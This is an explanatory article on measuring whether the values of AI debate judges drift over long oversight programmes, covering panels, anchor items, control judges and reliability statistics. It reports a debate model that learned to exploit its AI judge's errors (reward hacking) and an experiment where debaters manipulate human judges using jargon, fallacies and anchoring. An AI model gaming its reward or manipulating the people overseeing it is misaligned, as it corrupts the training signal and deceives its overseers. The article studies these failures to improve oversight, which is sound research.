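# Measuring Value Drift in AI Debate Judges with Panels, Anchor Items and Control Groups

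## What it means for a debate judge's values to drift, and how drift can be measured

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which of them won. Developers can then train the systems on the judge's verdicts. On a factual question, someone who knows the answer can point out a wrong verdict. But people also want AI advice on moral and political questions, where the verdict depends partly on the judge's values. Someone who judges such debates for months will read hundreds of skilled arguments about assisted dying, immigration or free speech, and their own views may change. If that happens, the systems will be trained on verdicts that reflect different views from those the judge started with.

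### The debate game and the verdict

The proposal goes back to Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. In its simplest form the game runs like this:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

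Suppose two AI agents debate where to go on vacation, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The Alaska agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali agent replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who would never have thought of passports can still follow the exchange and pick a winner. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that honest agents tend to win. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical claim. They also saw early on that debate might struggle with moral questions, because a judge may not be willing to give up a mistaken moral sentiment whatever the agents say.

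Verdicts shape the agents through reinforcement learning, a training method that makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely next time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe an example from Google DeepMind in which one agent solves a mathematics problem, a critic attacks the solution, and an AI judge votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Human votes cost far more, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a second model to predict human judges' decisions and using it to score most of the debates. This saves labour, but the model learns the judges' views as they stood when they gave the verdicts. If those views changed over a year, a model trained on that year's verdicts would learn a blend of the earlier and later ones.

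After training, the system can answer without a debate or a judge, so the judges affect those answers only through the habits the system learned in training.

### Who does the judging now

In the main debate-training experiments of 2026, the judge is another AI model. Kenton and colleagues used a frozen judge, whose parameters never changed. In a concurrent experiment that they discuss, Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics against a weaker AI judge. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reported that developers were using this sort of self-play mostly to generate synthetic training data, rather than as a live alignment method.

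People judge AI debates in experiments that measure their verdicts without training the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people gave verdicts after debates or comparable sessions run with Claude Opus 4.5, and no model learned from the results. Other researchers use AI models as substitutes for people, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) openly did in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. From the published record, a long programme of human judging seems to be planned rather than under way.

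However, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, could not rule out that the plan would need thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions. That is roughly a thousand interactions per person, and reading that much argument seems likely to affect anyone.

A frozen AI judge cannot drift in this way, but developers can still replace it. Kenton and colleagues think it is natural to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next. Anchor items, the fixed cases described below, would also work for comparing an AI judge with its successor, but most of the difficulties that follow concern people.

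### How the judge becomes part of the loop

Training becomes circular when the human judge can change. The judge rewards the agents' persuasive arguments, and the agents produce more of that kind. If reading the agents' arguments shifts the judge's views, the next round of rewards follows the shifted views, and the agents adapt to those.

Irving and colleagues did not model drift in the judge. In their one machine experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, which was an image classifier trained beforehand and then held fixed. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% under debate. They also considered agents that remember past debates, and concluded that this memory does not alter optimal play because an agent can treat each debate as a separate game. That argument does not cover a judge who carries something over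 from one debate to the next, since a losing argument today may make the judge easier to persuade in a debate next month. An agent rewarded one debate at a time has no direct reason to plan for this, but the judge's values can shift without anyone planning it.

The usual indicators of progress do not reveal the problem. Imagine that a trained debater wins 50% of its debates against a fixed older opponent in January and 62% in June, with the same people judging. The debater may have improved, or the judges may have warmed to the sort of argument it makes. One way to find out is to keep the January transcripts and have the judges decide them again in June. Write *W*(debates, judges) for the debater's win rate on a set of debates with a set of judges. Then:

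*W*(June, June) − *W*(January, January) = [*W*(January, June) − *W*(January, January)] + [*W*(June, June) − *W*(January, June)]

Suppose a debater wins 50% of its debates in January and 62% of a new set in June. If the June judges also score the January debates and award the debater 58% of them, then 8 of the 12 points come from a change in the judges, since the transcripts are the same. The other 4 come from the new debates. If the June judges had scored only the new debates, all 12 points would look like progress by the debater.

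Rising agreement among judges does not by itself show whether their values have drifted. If two judges agreed on 70% of verdicts in January and 85% in June, the debates may have become clearer, or the same arguments may have changed both judges' values.

A rising reward can mislead even when the judge does not change. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline without a critic, the reward rose while the accuracy of the solutions fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's errors. The researchers could see this because mathematics problems have answers to check against. Moral questions have no answer key, and a team using human judges on them would have to worry about both exploitation and drift.

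### What counts as drift

From here on, value drift means a lasting change in a judge's moral or political views that extends beyond a single verdict. A judge who feels strongly on the evening after a debate but has returned to normal a month later has not drifted. Neither has a judge who has changed their mind about only one proposal.

A judge who reads debates on whether a city should ban cars from its centre might oppose the ban in January and support it in June. She may have changed her mind only about that question. To check whether her values have shifted, researchers can ask a transfer question, which nobody debated but which depends on the same values, such as whether a government should tax sugary drinks to protect people's health. If her answer to that question has also changed, she may now put more weight on public health and less on individual choice.

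She may also have learned a fact. Perhaps a debater showed her that traffic fumes in the city kill more people than she had thought, and she always believed that deaths on that scale justify a ban. In that case, new information changed her view of the ban, and her values are the same as before. Researchers can partly separate changes in her values from changes in her factual beliefs by asking how many deaths she thinks the fumes cause, and by asking for her view of the ban if they caused a given number. But Irving and Askell point out that values are entangled with many facts about the world, and that nobody can fully separate them when building a model of what people want.

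Ratings can also change when values haven't. Suppose she rates how wrong it is to drive an old diesel through a crowded street, from 0 to 10. In January she says 7. By June she has read about many worse things and says 5, though she still ranks the act in the same place among other acts. She is using the scale differently, but she may still think the driver is just as wrong. Asking her which of two acts is worse avoids some of this problem because she doesn't have to choose a number.

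People answer inconsistently. A judge might answer 6 on Monday and 7 on Thursday even if nothing has happened to change her values. Asking the same question twice within a short period shows how much her answers vary in this way, which gives their test-retest reliability.

A change that survives all these checks is still not evidence of damage, because debate is supposed to change minds. Irving and Askell discuss defining alignment by the answers people would give with full knowledge and unlimited time to think (reflective equilibrium), and a judge moving toward that state would have to change her views. They also expect debate to correct the biases of strong judges and worsen those of weak ones. So a judge who cares more about farm animals after two hundred debates may have reflected well, or the more fluent debater may have worn her down. Her survey answers could be identical in either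 case, so repeated measurement can't settle which happened. That takes an argument about animals, or at least a close look at how she was persuaded.

Developers should want to know about the change either way. If a judge's verdicts in January and June reflect different values, a system trained on both learns from two standards, and someone ought to choose between them deliberately.

### Panels, anchor items and control judges

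Researchers measure drift mainly with three instruments. In a panel, they question the same people repeatedly, in rounds called waves, so that they can see who changed as well as whether the average did. An anchor item is a fixed question or case that the same person judges again at intervals. Control judges are comparable people who answer the same surveys and anchor items but judge no debates.

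Here is an invented example. One hundred judges say in January and again in June how far the state should be able to limit offensive speech, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (without restriction). One hundred control judges do the same. Their average answers are:

| Group | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 4.0 | 5.2 | +1.2 |
| Control judges | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.7 |

The panel of judges alone would suggest a shift of 1.2 points. But the control judges moved as well, perhaps because an online hate campaign ended in violence that spring and filled the news, or because answering the January survey started them thinking. The observed change has several parts:

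**observed change = effect of judging + effect of world events + effect of being measured + noise**

The control judges experienced the same news and the same surveys, so their average change of 0.7 estimates the combined effect of the two. Subtracting it leaves an estimate of 0.5 for the effect of judging, which is uncertain because both averages are noisy.

An anchor item might be a short description of a town that refuses a permit for a march whose organisers insult a religious minority. In this example, 40 of the 100 judges side with the town in January and 48 do in June, while the number among the control judges goes from 40 to 43. The text is the same each time, so better debaters or harder questions cannot explain the difference. Repeating the item a few days after the January wave would measure the noise. If 12 judges switch sides between those two waves, some in each direction, a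 switch by any single judge in June means very little and only the movement of the group is worth interpreting.

| Instrument | What it supplies | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | The observed change, person by person | All four terms |
| Anchor items | The observed change on an unaltered case; the size of the noise, from repeats close together | Judging, world events and being measured |
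| Control judges | World events and being measured, as one sum; by subtraction, the effect of judging | World events with being measured |

Separating the parts of that last sum requires another group who answer the survey only in June. If they are comparable to the original group, they have lived through the same events but have no earlier survey to react to.

The effects may not add up as the equation assumes. A judge who spends her working day on arguments about free speech might react more strongly to the hate campaign than a control judge would, and subtracting the control group's change would then count her extra reaction as an effect of judging. In one sense that is fair, since she would not have reacted so strongly without the job, but the same programme would produce a smaller effect in a quieter year.

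The equation separates changes by cause but doesn't identify what kind of change occurred. The 0.5 points that judging produced could be drift, newly learned facts or a stretched rating scale. Comparison with control judges can't tell these apart, because control judges have read none of the debates. Telling them apart requires transfer questions, stipulated facts and direct comparisons.

### What researchers have asked about judges so far

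The case for studying judges comes largely from Irving and Askell. They argued that AI alignment depends on uncertainties about human reasoning and bias that only experiments on people can resolve, and that AI safety researchers, most of them trained in machine learning, lack the background to run such experiments well. They proposed starting immediately with human debaters, because AI systems were too weak at the time. Their open questions include how well untrained people judge, whether good judges can be identified and taught, whether skill carries over between subjects, which questions and debate formats suit people best, and whether teams do better than individuals. None of the questions concerns judges whose values change during the work. Irving and Askell expected findings about people to outlast any particular technique, writing that "The algorithms may change; humans will not." That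 is reasonable for people in general, but individuals do change. Irving and Askell cite evidence that brief training in probability improved people's forecasts one to two years later. This was a lasting change in skill, not values, but it came from far less exposure than a thousand debates.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since built on their list. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda covers systematic error in human verdicts and whether to weight verdicts by confidence, pool them, or let judges talk before deciding. It also calls for trials of oversight methods with human participants, and for experiments on whether small changes to a method's input produce large changes in its output. The agenda does not cover drift either. Its problem statement assumes that each output has a quality that someone could in theory know, which fits code and medicine better than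 the questions on which judges' values matter most.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) criticise current oversight methods for assuming that a single person can give a clear and correct judgement on each piece of a problem. They also warn that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. If the reviewers themselves change, the errors they miss may change too.

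The workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, comes closest to naming the problem. It observes that human values "evolve over time" and asks how dealing with AI systems changes them, while current methods aim at a fixed human target. Yet *AI alignment is a human problem*, also by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgement, contested values and limited attention, but not change in the supervisor over time.

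Nobody appears to have published a study that follows debate judges through a long training programme. Carro and colleagues mention none in their review of debate experiments. In their own experiment, each person judged only one debate, so that one debate could not affect how they judged the next. That design suited their purposes, but a study of drift would need to measure that effect.

The available evidence therefore comes from people doing something similar to part of a debate judge's job. Some rated the same item twice, which shows how much answers vary when little has happened in between. Others judged a changing mix of cases, argued with a chatbot and answered again two weeks later, or spent weeks watching different news and were compared with a control group. Each study isolates part of what happens to a long-serving judge. However, a debate judge always hears an opponent's reply,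 which a television viewer usually doesn't, and this difference could matter a good deal.

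## What single-session debate experiments show about judges' beliefs

Researchers can test whether an opponent's reply matters by comparing debate with consultancy. In a consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question it, with no opponent. The researchers assign the answer, which is wrong about half the time. This comparison can't measure the effect of reading AI arguments versus reading none, because judges read them in both formats.

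### Judges who already had a view

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with consultancy. They screened 650 candidates and selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the COVID-19 pandemic and half with sceptical ones. In each session, the judge read a factual claim, for instance that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The judge marked it true or false, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, went through three rounds of argument from GPT-4o (an OpenAI model) and answered again. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles, so the researchers could score both answers. They analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

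| Judges' prior view | Session | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 19.9% |

The last two columns are shares of all sessions. Most of those figures can be calculated from the accuracies and overall rates of changed answers that Rahman and colleagues report.

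Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both belief groups. The abstract's figures, +15.2% for mainstream judges and +4.7% for sceptical ones, are the gaps between final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. The mainstream gap is wide mostly because consultancy lowered those judges' accuracy. The sceptics' gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and neither was the test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's prior view (p = 0.13). In the conference abstract, which adds claims about climate change, debate's lead over consultancy is 4 to 10% across the two subjects.

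Mainstream judges corrected their mistakes equally often in debates and consultancies, but they abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies and only 8.6% of debates. So the opposing debater seems to have helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers.

A lone adviser can be very persuasive. When the adviser opposed the judge's first answer, the judge switched in 133 of 223 sessions (60%). When the adviser agreed with the judge, the judge still switched in 31 of 225 (14%). Some of the judges in those 31 sessions probably noticed how weak the case for their own side was, and others may have just answered differently the second time. We can't tell how many did each, because no group answered twice without reading arguments in between. Judges also changed their answers in 26% of the debates, and an unknown part of that is noise for the same reason. To estimate this noise,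 a drift study would need control judges who answer twice without reading arguments.

A study of moral debates would have no answer key, so it could report how many judges moved in each direction on assisted dying but could not fill in the last two columns of the table.

Confidence ratings capture changes in belief that true-or-false answers miss. A judge whose confidence that a claim is true falls from 90% to 55% after a debate still calls it true, despite a large change in belief. Rahman and colleagues weighted confidence by correctness, so that a positive change means movement towards the truth. Debate changed this score by +14.6 for sceptical judges and +15.3 for mainstream judges, while consultancy changed it by +6.9 and −12.6 respectively.

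The ratings also help predict who will change. Among judges who began with a wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence (40 or less) and 33.3% of those with high confidence (70 or more). People tend to be surer of their views on abortion than on cloth masks, so researchers studying moral debates should probably plan for less change in belief per debate.

### One debate each

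Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which most people have weak beliefs, such as mirror life and exascale computing. Their five experiments had 507 participants, and the main debate result comes from 92 of them. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that engineers have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound, or that they have not. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic, read one debate about those statements, and chose again.

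Accuracy on the specific statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), with nineteen people switching from the wrong answer to the right one and four switching the other way. The debates very probably helped, because 35% of those who began wrong switched, compared with 11% of those who began right. If people had been guessing both times, accuracy would also have risen from below 50%, but both groups would have switched at about the same rate.

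In the consultancy experiment, the accuracy of 80 people went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Debate raised confidence by less, from 58 to 68. A drift study on moral questions would have no accuracy figure to compare with confidence, so it would be a mistake to read rising confidence as a sign that judges are improving.

Carro and colleagues also balanced their groups by randomly removing responses from whichever side was too large, so that about half the people started with the right general belief and half with the wrong one. On the specific question, people with the wrong general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, and people with the right one improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is significant on its own.

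A balance of starting views would be at least as useful for measuring drift. Suppose half the judges rate their support for an immigration cap at 7 out of 10 and half at 3. If a year of debates brings them to 6 and 4, the average stays at 5 and hides the change. A study can detect this convergence if it includes both camps and records each judge's starting view. If nearly all the judges began at 7, a fall to 6 could mean either that they were moving towards the middle or that they were simply moving against the cap.

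Running such studies on AI models instructed to hold particular beliefs would be much cheaper, but the evidence so far is discouraging. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the wrong general belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%, whereas people with the wrong belief more than doubled theirs. Accuracy did rise for some other models. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched their participants' demographics and COVID-19 beliefs, and it agreed with the human verdict in 66% of debates, compared with 68% without a persona. A simulated judge may be useful for testing the materials, but it's a poor guide to how a particular kind of person will change.

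### Testing whether a change spreads

A debate may change a judge's answer to the question debated without changing any of their other beliefs. Transfer questions test whether the change extends further, and Carro and colleagues ran what they describe as the first test of this kind in debate research. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same general topic. For example, a judge might read a debate about whether the American government in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or only funded research and gave up. The judge then has to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. A judge who has concluded from the debate that such aircraft carried passengers should find the commercial flight more plausible.

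Accuracy was 50.56% on the questions people answered before the debate and 58.43% on related questions afterwards (p = 1.0). This result doesn't establish Carro and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit of debate transfers to related subtopics, though the conclusion may be true.

People answered different questions before and after, so the 7.9-point rise could mean that the later questions were easier. For this reason, the researchers tested the final accuracy against chance instead. Fifty-two of the 89 people answered correctly, and 89 people flipping coins would do at least that well about 7% of the time. A two-sided test would give a p-value of roughly 0.14. The published value of 1.0 is higher because it includes a correction for the study's many other tests. The experiment can't distinguish a modest transfer effect from luck, but the p-value of 1.0 isn't evidence that the effect is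 zero.

Carro and colleagues also point out that people finished with nearly the same accuracy whether they answered the debated question or a related one. The difference was 0.8 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 15.0 points in favour of the related question to 13.3 points in favour of the debated one. The whole gain on the debated question was only 16.3 points, so the result is compatible with all of that gain carrying over to the related question or very little of it. The two groups also started about 9 points apart, so similar final accuracy doesn't mean they gained the same amount.

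The results by belief group are ambiguous too. People with the wrong general belief scored 31.3% before the debate and 47.9% on the related question after it, while people with the right general belief fell from 73.2% to 70.7%. The first group's rise could be transfer, but their scores would also rise if the later questions depended less on the general belief, because people would then be closer to guessing, which gives 50%. The link was fairly loose to begin with, as people's specific answers matched their general beliefs 67% of the time across the human experiments before they read anything.

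A better test would put the transfer question to everyone both before and after, and would include people who read a debate about something unrelated:

**transfer effect = change after a related debate − change after an unrelated debate**

In a hypothetical experiment, judges rate their support for a tax on sugary drinks from 0 to 10 before and after reading a debate. The average rises from 5.0 to 5.6 among judges who read a debate on banning cars from the city centre, and from 5.0 to 5.2 among those who read one on museum charges. The estimated transfer effect is the difference between these changes, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Because both groups read a debate and answered the same question twice, the subtraction removes the effects of the question's difficulty and of reading a debate on any topic.

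In the supersonic example, transfer is an inference from one fact to another, and Carro and colleagues made that inference easier by requiring the debaters to argue in line with the general statement throughout. A transfer question about values should depend on the same value as the debated question but on different facts. The sugar tax qualifies because it doesn't depend on how many people traffic fumes kill. A diesel tax would be a bad choice because a judge who had learned something new about fumes would probably support it without changing their values.

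It also helps to include a question whose rating the same shift in values would lower, such as whether shops should be free to sell unpasteurised milk. A judge who now cares more about public health should rate the sugar tax higher and the milk question lower, while one who has only become more agreeable will rate both higher.

No one has run this test on debate judges with moral questions. Carro and colleagues considered questions without a correct answer but left them out because a change of view would not show that the judge's judgement had improved, and so would not show that the training signal had improved. They plan a separate paper on such questions. This was the right decision for their purpose, but it means the best available transfer test concerns beliefs about technology.

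### Why a moved verdict is not yet a moved value

Judges' verdicts can change even when their values don't. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models debate which of two suspects was the culprit in a short detective story. They then rewrote only one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a weakness in human judgement, using greater length, professional jargon, logical fallacies or attempts to anchor the reader on information from earlier in the debate. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. 369 people judged one debate each.

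The verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers estimated this with a simple model, in which *X* is 1 if the manipulation helped side A, −1 if it helped side B and 0 if there was none:

logit *P*(A wins) = *α* + *βX*

The logit turns a probability into a number that can take any value, and *β* measures the strength of the manipulation's effect. The 8.6 points are half the difference between A's chances when the manipulation helped A and when it helped B.

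That average covers only manipulations that had passed a screening. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away, so ordinary rhetoric might well have a smaller effect. None of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself. The researchers also instructed the debaters to use these techniques, so the experiment doesn't show whether debaters would learn them from training.

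None of this is evidence of value drift. Nobody arrives with a moral commitment to the guilt of a fictional suspect, and Liu and colleagues had no reason to ask for anyone's opinion before the debate. In a debate about free speech the judge's values would matter, and the model would need another term:

logit *P*(A wins) = *α* + *βX* + *γV*

*V* is how far the judge's own values favour side A, and value drift is a lasting change in *V*. A long and confident speech can win the verdict through *X* without changing *V*, and an equally long speech for the other side can reverse the verdict a week later. Verdicts alone don't show which term changed, so researchers have to measure *V* separately by asking about the judge's views outside any debate.

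The judge's susceptibility, *β*, could change as well. In the detective study, people who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the manipulation may have protected them. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so people who had already rejected an argument may have been more willing to call it biased. If practice does make judges better at spotting manipulation, their verdicts in June will differ from those in January even though their values are the same. Researchers could test for this by giving experienced and new judges matched versions of the same debates, one with the manipulation and one without.

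Speaking order may also have affected the results. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, and each kept the same order in every version, so the difference may come from the stories themselves. A drift study can avoid this problem by reversing the order of each debate for half of its judges.

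### From one debate to many

Carro and colleagues had each person judge only one debate, which ruled out carry-over from one debate to the verdict on the next. For the same reason, reanalyzing their results can't show how judging earlier debates affects a judge.

Nor is it possible to multiply the effect of one debate by the number of debates. Suppose that each debate pushes a judge's rating of some issue by *e* points in the same direction, and that a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next debate. After *n* debates the shift is:

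*e*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹), which approaches *e*/(1 − *r*)

If *e* = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10 and half of the shift survives each time, the judge ends up 0.2 points from where they began. If 90% survives, they end up a full point away. If 99% survives, the formula gives 10 points, the full length of the scale. Real judges would resist long before that, and wins for opposing sides would partly cancel out. Still, a single-session result is compatible with either negligible or very large drift, because it provides an estimate of *e* but not of *r*.

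Estimating *r* requires measuring the same people's beliefs again later. Some chatbot experiments have questioned participants again after two weeks, but these debate experiments did not measure beliefs after the session ended. Even a later survey would not be enough if everyone had judged only once, because the effect of the fiftieth debate may be smaller than that of the first or fade more slowly.

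Of the three experiments, only the COVID-19 study could show carry-over. Its judges averaged 8.8 debates of about 11 minutes each, or roughly an hour and a half, besides the consultancies. Rahman and colleagues' statistical models gave each participant a separate baseline, which allows for repeated answers from one person, but included no term for the order of the sessions. If their public data record that order, someone could examine the answers judges gave before each debate, when they had read nothing about the new claim. If sceptical judges' pre-debate answers grew more mainstream from one session to the next, on claims in random order, that would be an early sign of carry-over. This evidence would be limited to factual beliefs about a virus after about nine debates, whereas a long-serving judge might read a thousand.

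## Anchor items: 63 scientists rate the same idea twice

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) gives a better sense of the noise that the debate experiments couldn't measure. Researchers at Duke University rated a set of research ideas, then about three weeks later rated a second set that included one idea from the first. The ideas had nothing to do with morality and nobody argued for them. But Zhang and colleagues used the repeated idea as an anchor item, to tell whether higher ratings came from better ideas or more generous raters.

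### One old idea among six new ones

The 63 researchers came from six departments, from biomedical engineering to sociology. In each wave they read seven ideas in random order. GPT-4o wrote six of them. The seventh came from a recent paper by other scientists in a closely related field, and it was the same in both waves. A language model rewrote it in the same template as the AI ideas so that its style wouldn't reveal its source, and nobody told the participants that they would see an idea twice. They rated each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10. The median gap between waves was 23 days.

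Between the waves, Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the AI ideas. Their system had generated 100 candidates for each participant, and an AI evaluator had picked the best six using weights that the team set by hand. The team then adjusted the evaluator to match the scores from 41 faculty members, and it picked six again from the same 100. If the adjustment worked, the second six should have scored higher than the first.

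They did, by 0.29 points. But the same people's scores for the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtracted one change from the other for each participant:

**corrected gain = change in the AI ideas' scores − change in the repeated idea's score**

For instance, someone might give the AI ideas an average of 5.0 in the first wave and 5.8 in the second, and give the repeated idea 6 and then 7. The AI ideas gained 0.8, but this person became one point more generous, so the corrected gain is −0.2. Across all 63 participants, the corrected gain averaged −0.156 (P = 0.611), so the apparent benefit of alignment disappeared after the correction.

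That doesn't show that alignment failed. The P-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.77 to 0.45, so the second set could really have been better by almost half a point. Most of this uncertainty probably comes from the repeated idea, because in each wave the correction depends on a single rating, while the AI score averages six.

The subtraction also assumes that the anchor's score moved as much as the score of a new idea of constant quality would have. The anchor was the only idea that participants saw twice. If an idea seems more sensible on a second reading, its score will rise even when people judge new ideas as strictly as before, and the correction will subtract too much. Zhang and colleagues say they can't rule this out. The other ideas in the set may also affect the anchor's score, which is a problem for moral cases too.

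### Two versions of the result

These figures come from a revision of March 2026. The first version, from 2025, reported a larger rise that was statistically significant.

| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 57 | 63 |
| Change on the repeated idea | +0.61 | +0.44 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.19 to 1.04 | −0.12 to 1.01 |
| P-value | 0.005 | 0.121 |
| Reliability (ICC) | 0.721 | 0.586 |
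| Change on the AI ideas | +0.28 | +0.29 |
| Corrected gain | −0.33 | −0.16 |

For the first version, Zhang and colleagues removed three of 60 researchers for extreme inconsistency. This was risky in a study of consistency, because removing the people who changed most makes the rest look steadier. The revision includes everyone. In the full sample, the average rise is smaller and individual changes vary more, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, up from 1.6 in the first version. Either difference alone would have left the P-value just under 0.05.

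The revision also reports results under seven rules for removing outliers. Across these seven analyses and the one with no removals, the average rise ranges from 0.31 to 0.48 points and is significant only once (P = 0.036). Four of the rules remove just one of the 63 researchers, which cuts the average rise by about 30%, from 0.44 to 0.31. A drop that large implies that this person raised their score for the idea by eight or nine points out of ten. They may have misread the scale the first time or come to like the idea much more.

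Zhang and colleagues also had a separate group of 24 researchers rate the same seven ideas in both waves, to check whether familiarity with the survey raises scores. Scores rose by 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.51), which they interpret as evidence that it doesn't. But if scientists' standards had loosened over those weeks, that should also have raised this group's scores. The result is therefore about as much evidence against drift as against an effect of familiarity, and it isn't very strong evidence against either, since the interval includes 0.44.

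The revision keeps the title's claim that scientific judgement drifts, but its figures are compatible with no average drift or with a rise of a whole point. The measurement of how inconsistent the individual scientists were still holds, and Zhang and colleagues now describe it as their primary finding.

### How far one person must move

To measure test-retest reliability, researchers treat each score as the sum of a stable part and an error. The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is the stable part's share of the variance:

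**ICC = stable variance / (stable variance + error variance)**

An ICC of 1 means that everybody repeats their first score. At 0, someone's first score doesn't help predict whether their second will be above or below average. The revision's ICC of 0.586 means that about 59% of the variance came from lasting differences in how generous the researchers were and how good an idea each had to rate, and the other 41% was error.

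The ICC depends on how varied the group is, so it can be a misleading way to compare groups. The standard error of measurement (SEM) expresses the error in points on the scale:

**SEM = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − ICC)**

Zhang and colleagues report an SEM of 1.585, which implies that the scores had a standard deviation of about 2.46. If another group made errors of the same size but its scores had a standard deviation of only 1.8, its ICC would be about 0.22. A team that recruited all its debate judges from one political camp could easily get an ICC that low, even if each judge was as consistent as these scientists.

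A change is the difference between two scores, and both contain error. The errors have a combined standard deviation of √2 × 1.585, or 2.24 points. If nothing but error is involved, 95% of changes will be smaller than:

**1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points**

A scientist who gave the idea 4 in the first wave and 8 in the second has therefore not clearly changed their mind. Because scores are whole numbers, a clear change requires a move of at least five points, which is half the scale.

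Some of this "error" may be real changes of opinion. During those three weeks, one scientist might have read a paper that made the idea look hopeless, and another a paper that made it look promising. The formula counts both changes as noise because they differ from the average change. Repeating an item after two or three days would leave less time for real changes, but people would also be more likely to remember their first rating.

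An average over many people is much more precise. Zhang and colleagues report the rise as a standardised effect, *d*z = 0.198, which is the mean change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. That standard deviation is therefore 0.44/0.198, or about 2.2 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of this size at the usual 5% level, the number of raters needed is roughly:

***n* ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.198)² ≈ 200**

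The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 63 raters, the smallest effect detectable at those levels was about 0.78 points, and the chance of detecting a true rise of 0.44 was only about one in three. So the lack of a significant result in the revision is weak evidence that scientists' standards stayed the same.

### Why one anchor is too few

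Recruiting 200 judges is one solution. Another is to give each judge more anchors, because errors in different directions partly cancel when researchers average the answers. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* items when each has reliability *r*:

***r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)**

With five anchors as reliable as the scientists' repeated idea, this is 5 × 0.586 / (1 + 4 × 0.586) = 0.88. The threshold for an individual change and the number of raters fall as well:

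| Anchors per person | Reliability of the average | Individual change that exceeds noise | Raters needed to detect 0.44 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 4.4 | about 200 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 2.5 | about 67 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 2.0 | about 40 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 1.4 | about 20 |

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if a judge's errors on different anchors are independent. A judge in a bad mood on the day of the survey may rate every anchor more harshly. If the errors on any two anchors have a correlation of 0.2, the reliability of five anchors falls from 0.88 to 0.80, and adding more anchors can't raise it above 0.88. Splitting the anchors across several days should help.

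The last column also assumes that every judge's true change is the same. If true changes vary between judges with a standard deviation of one point, ten anchors will require about 56 judges, because adding anchors doesn't reduce this variation.

The formula also applies only to items that measure the same thing. Averaging an anchor about assisted dying with one about trade tariffs could produce a number that means very little. A study of several values needs several anchors for each value.

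### How steady moral answers are

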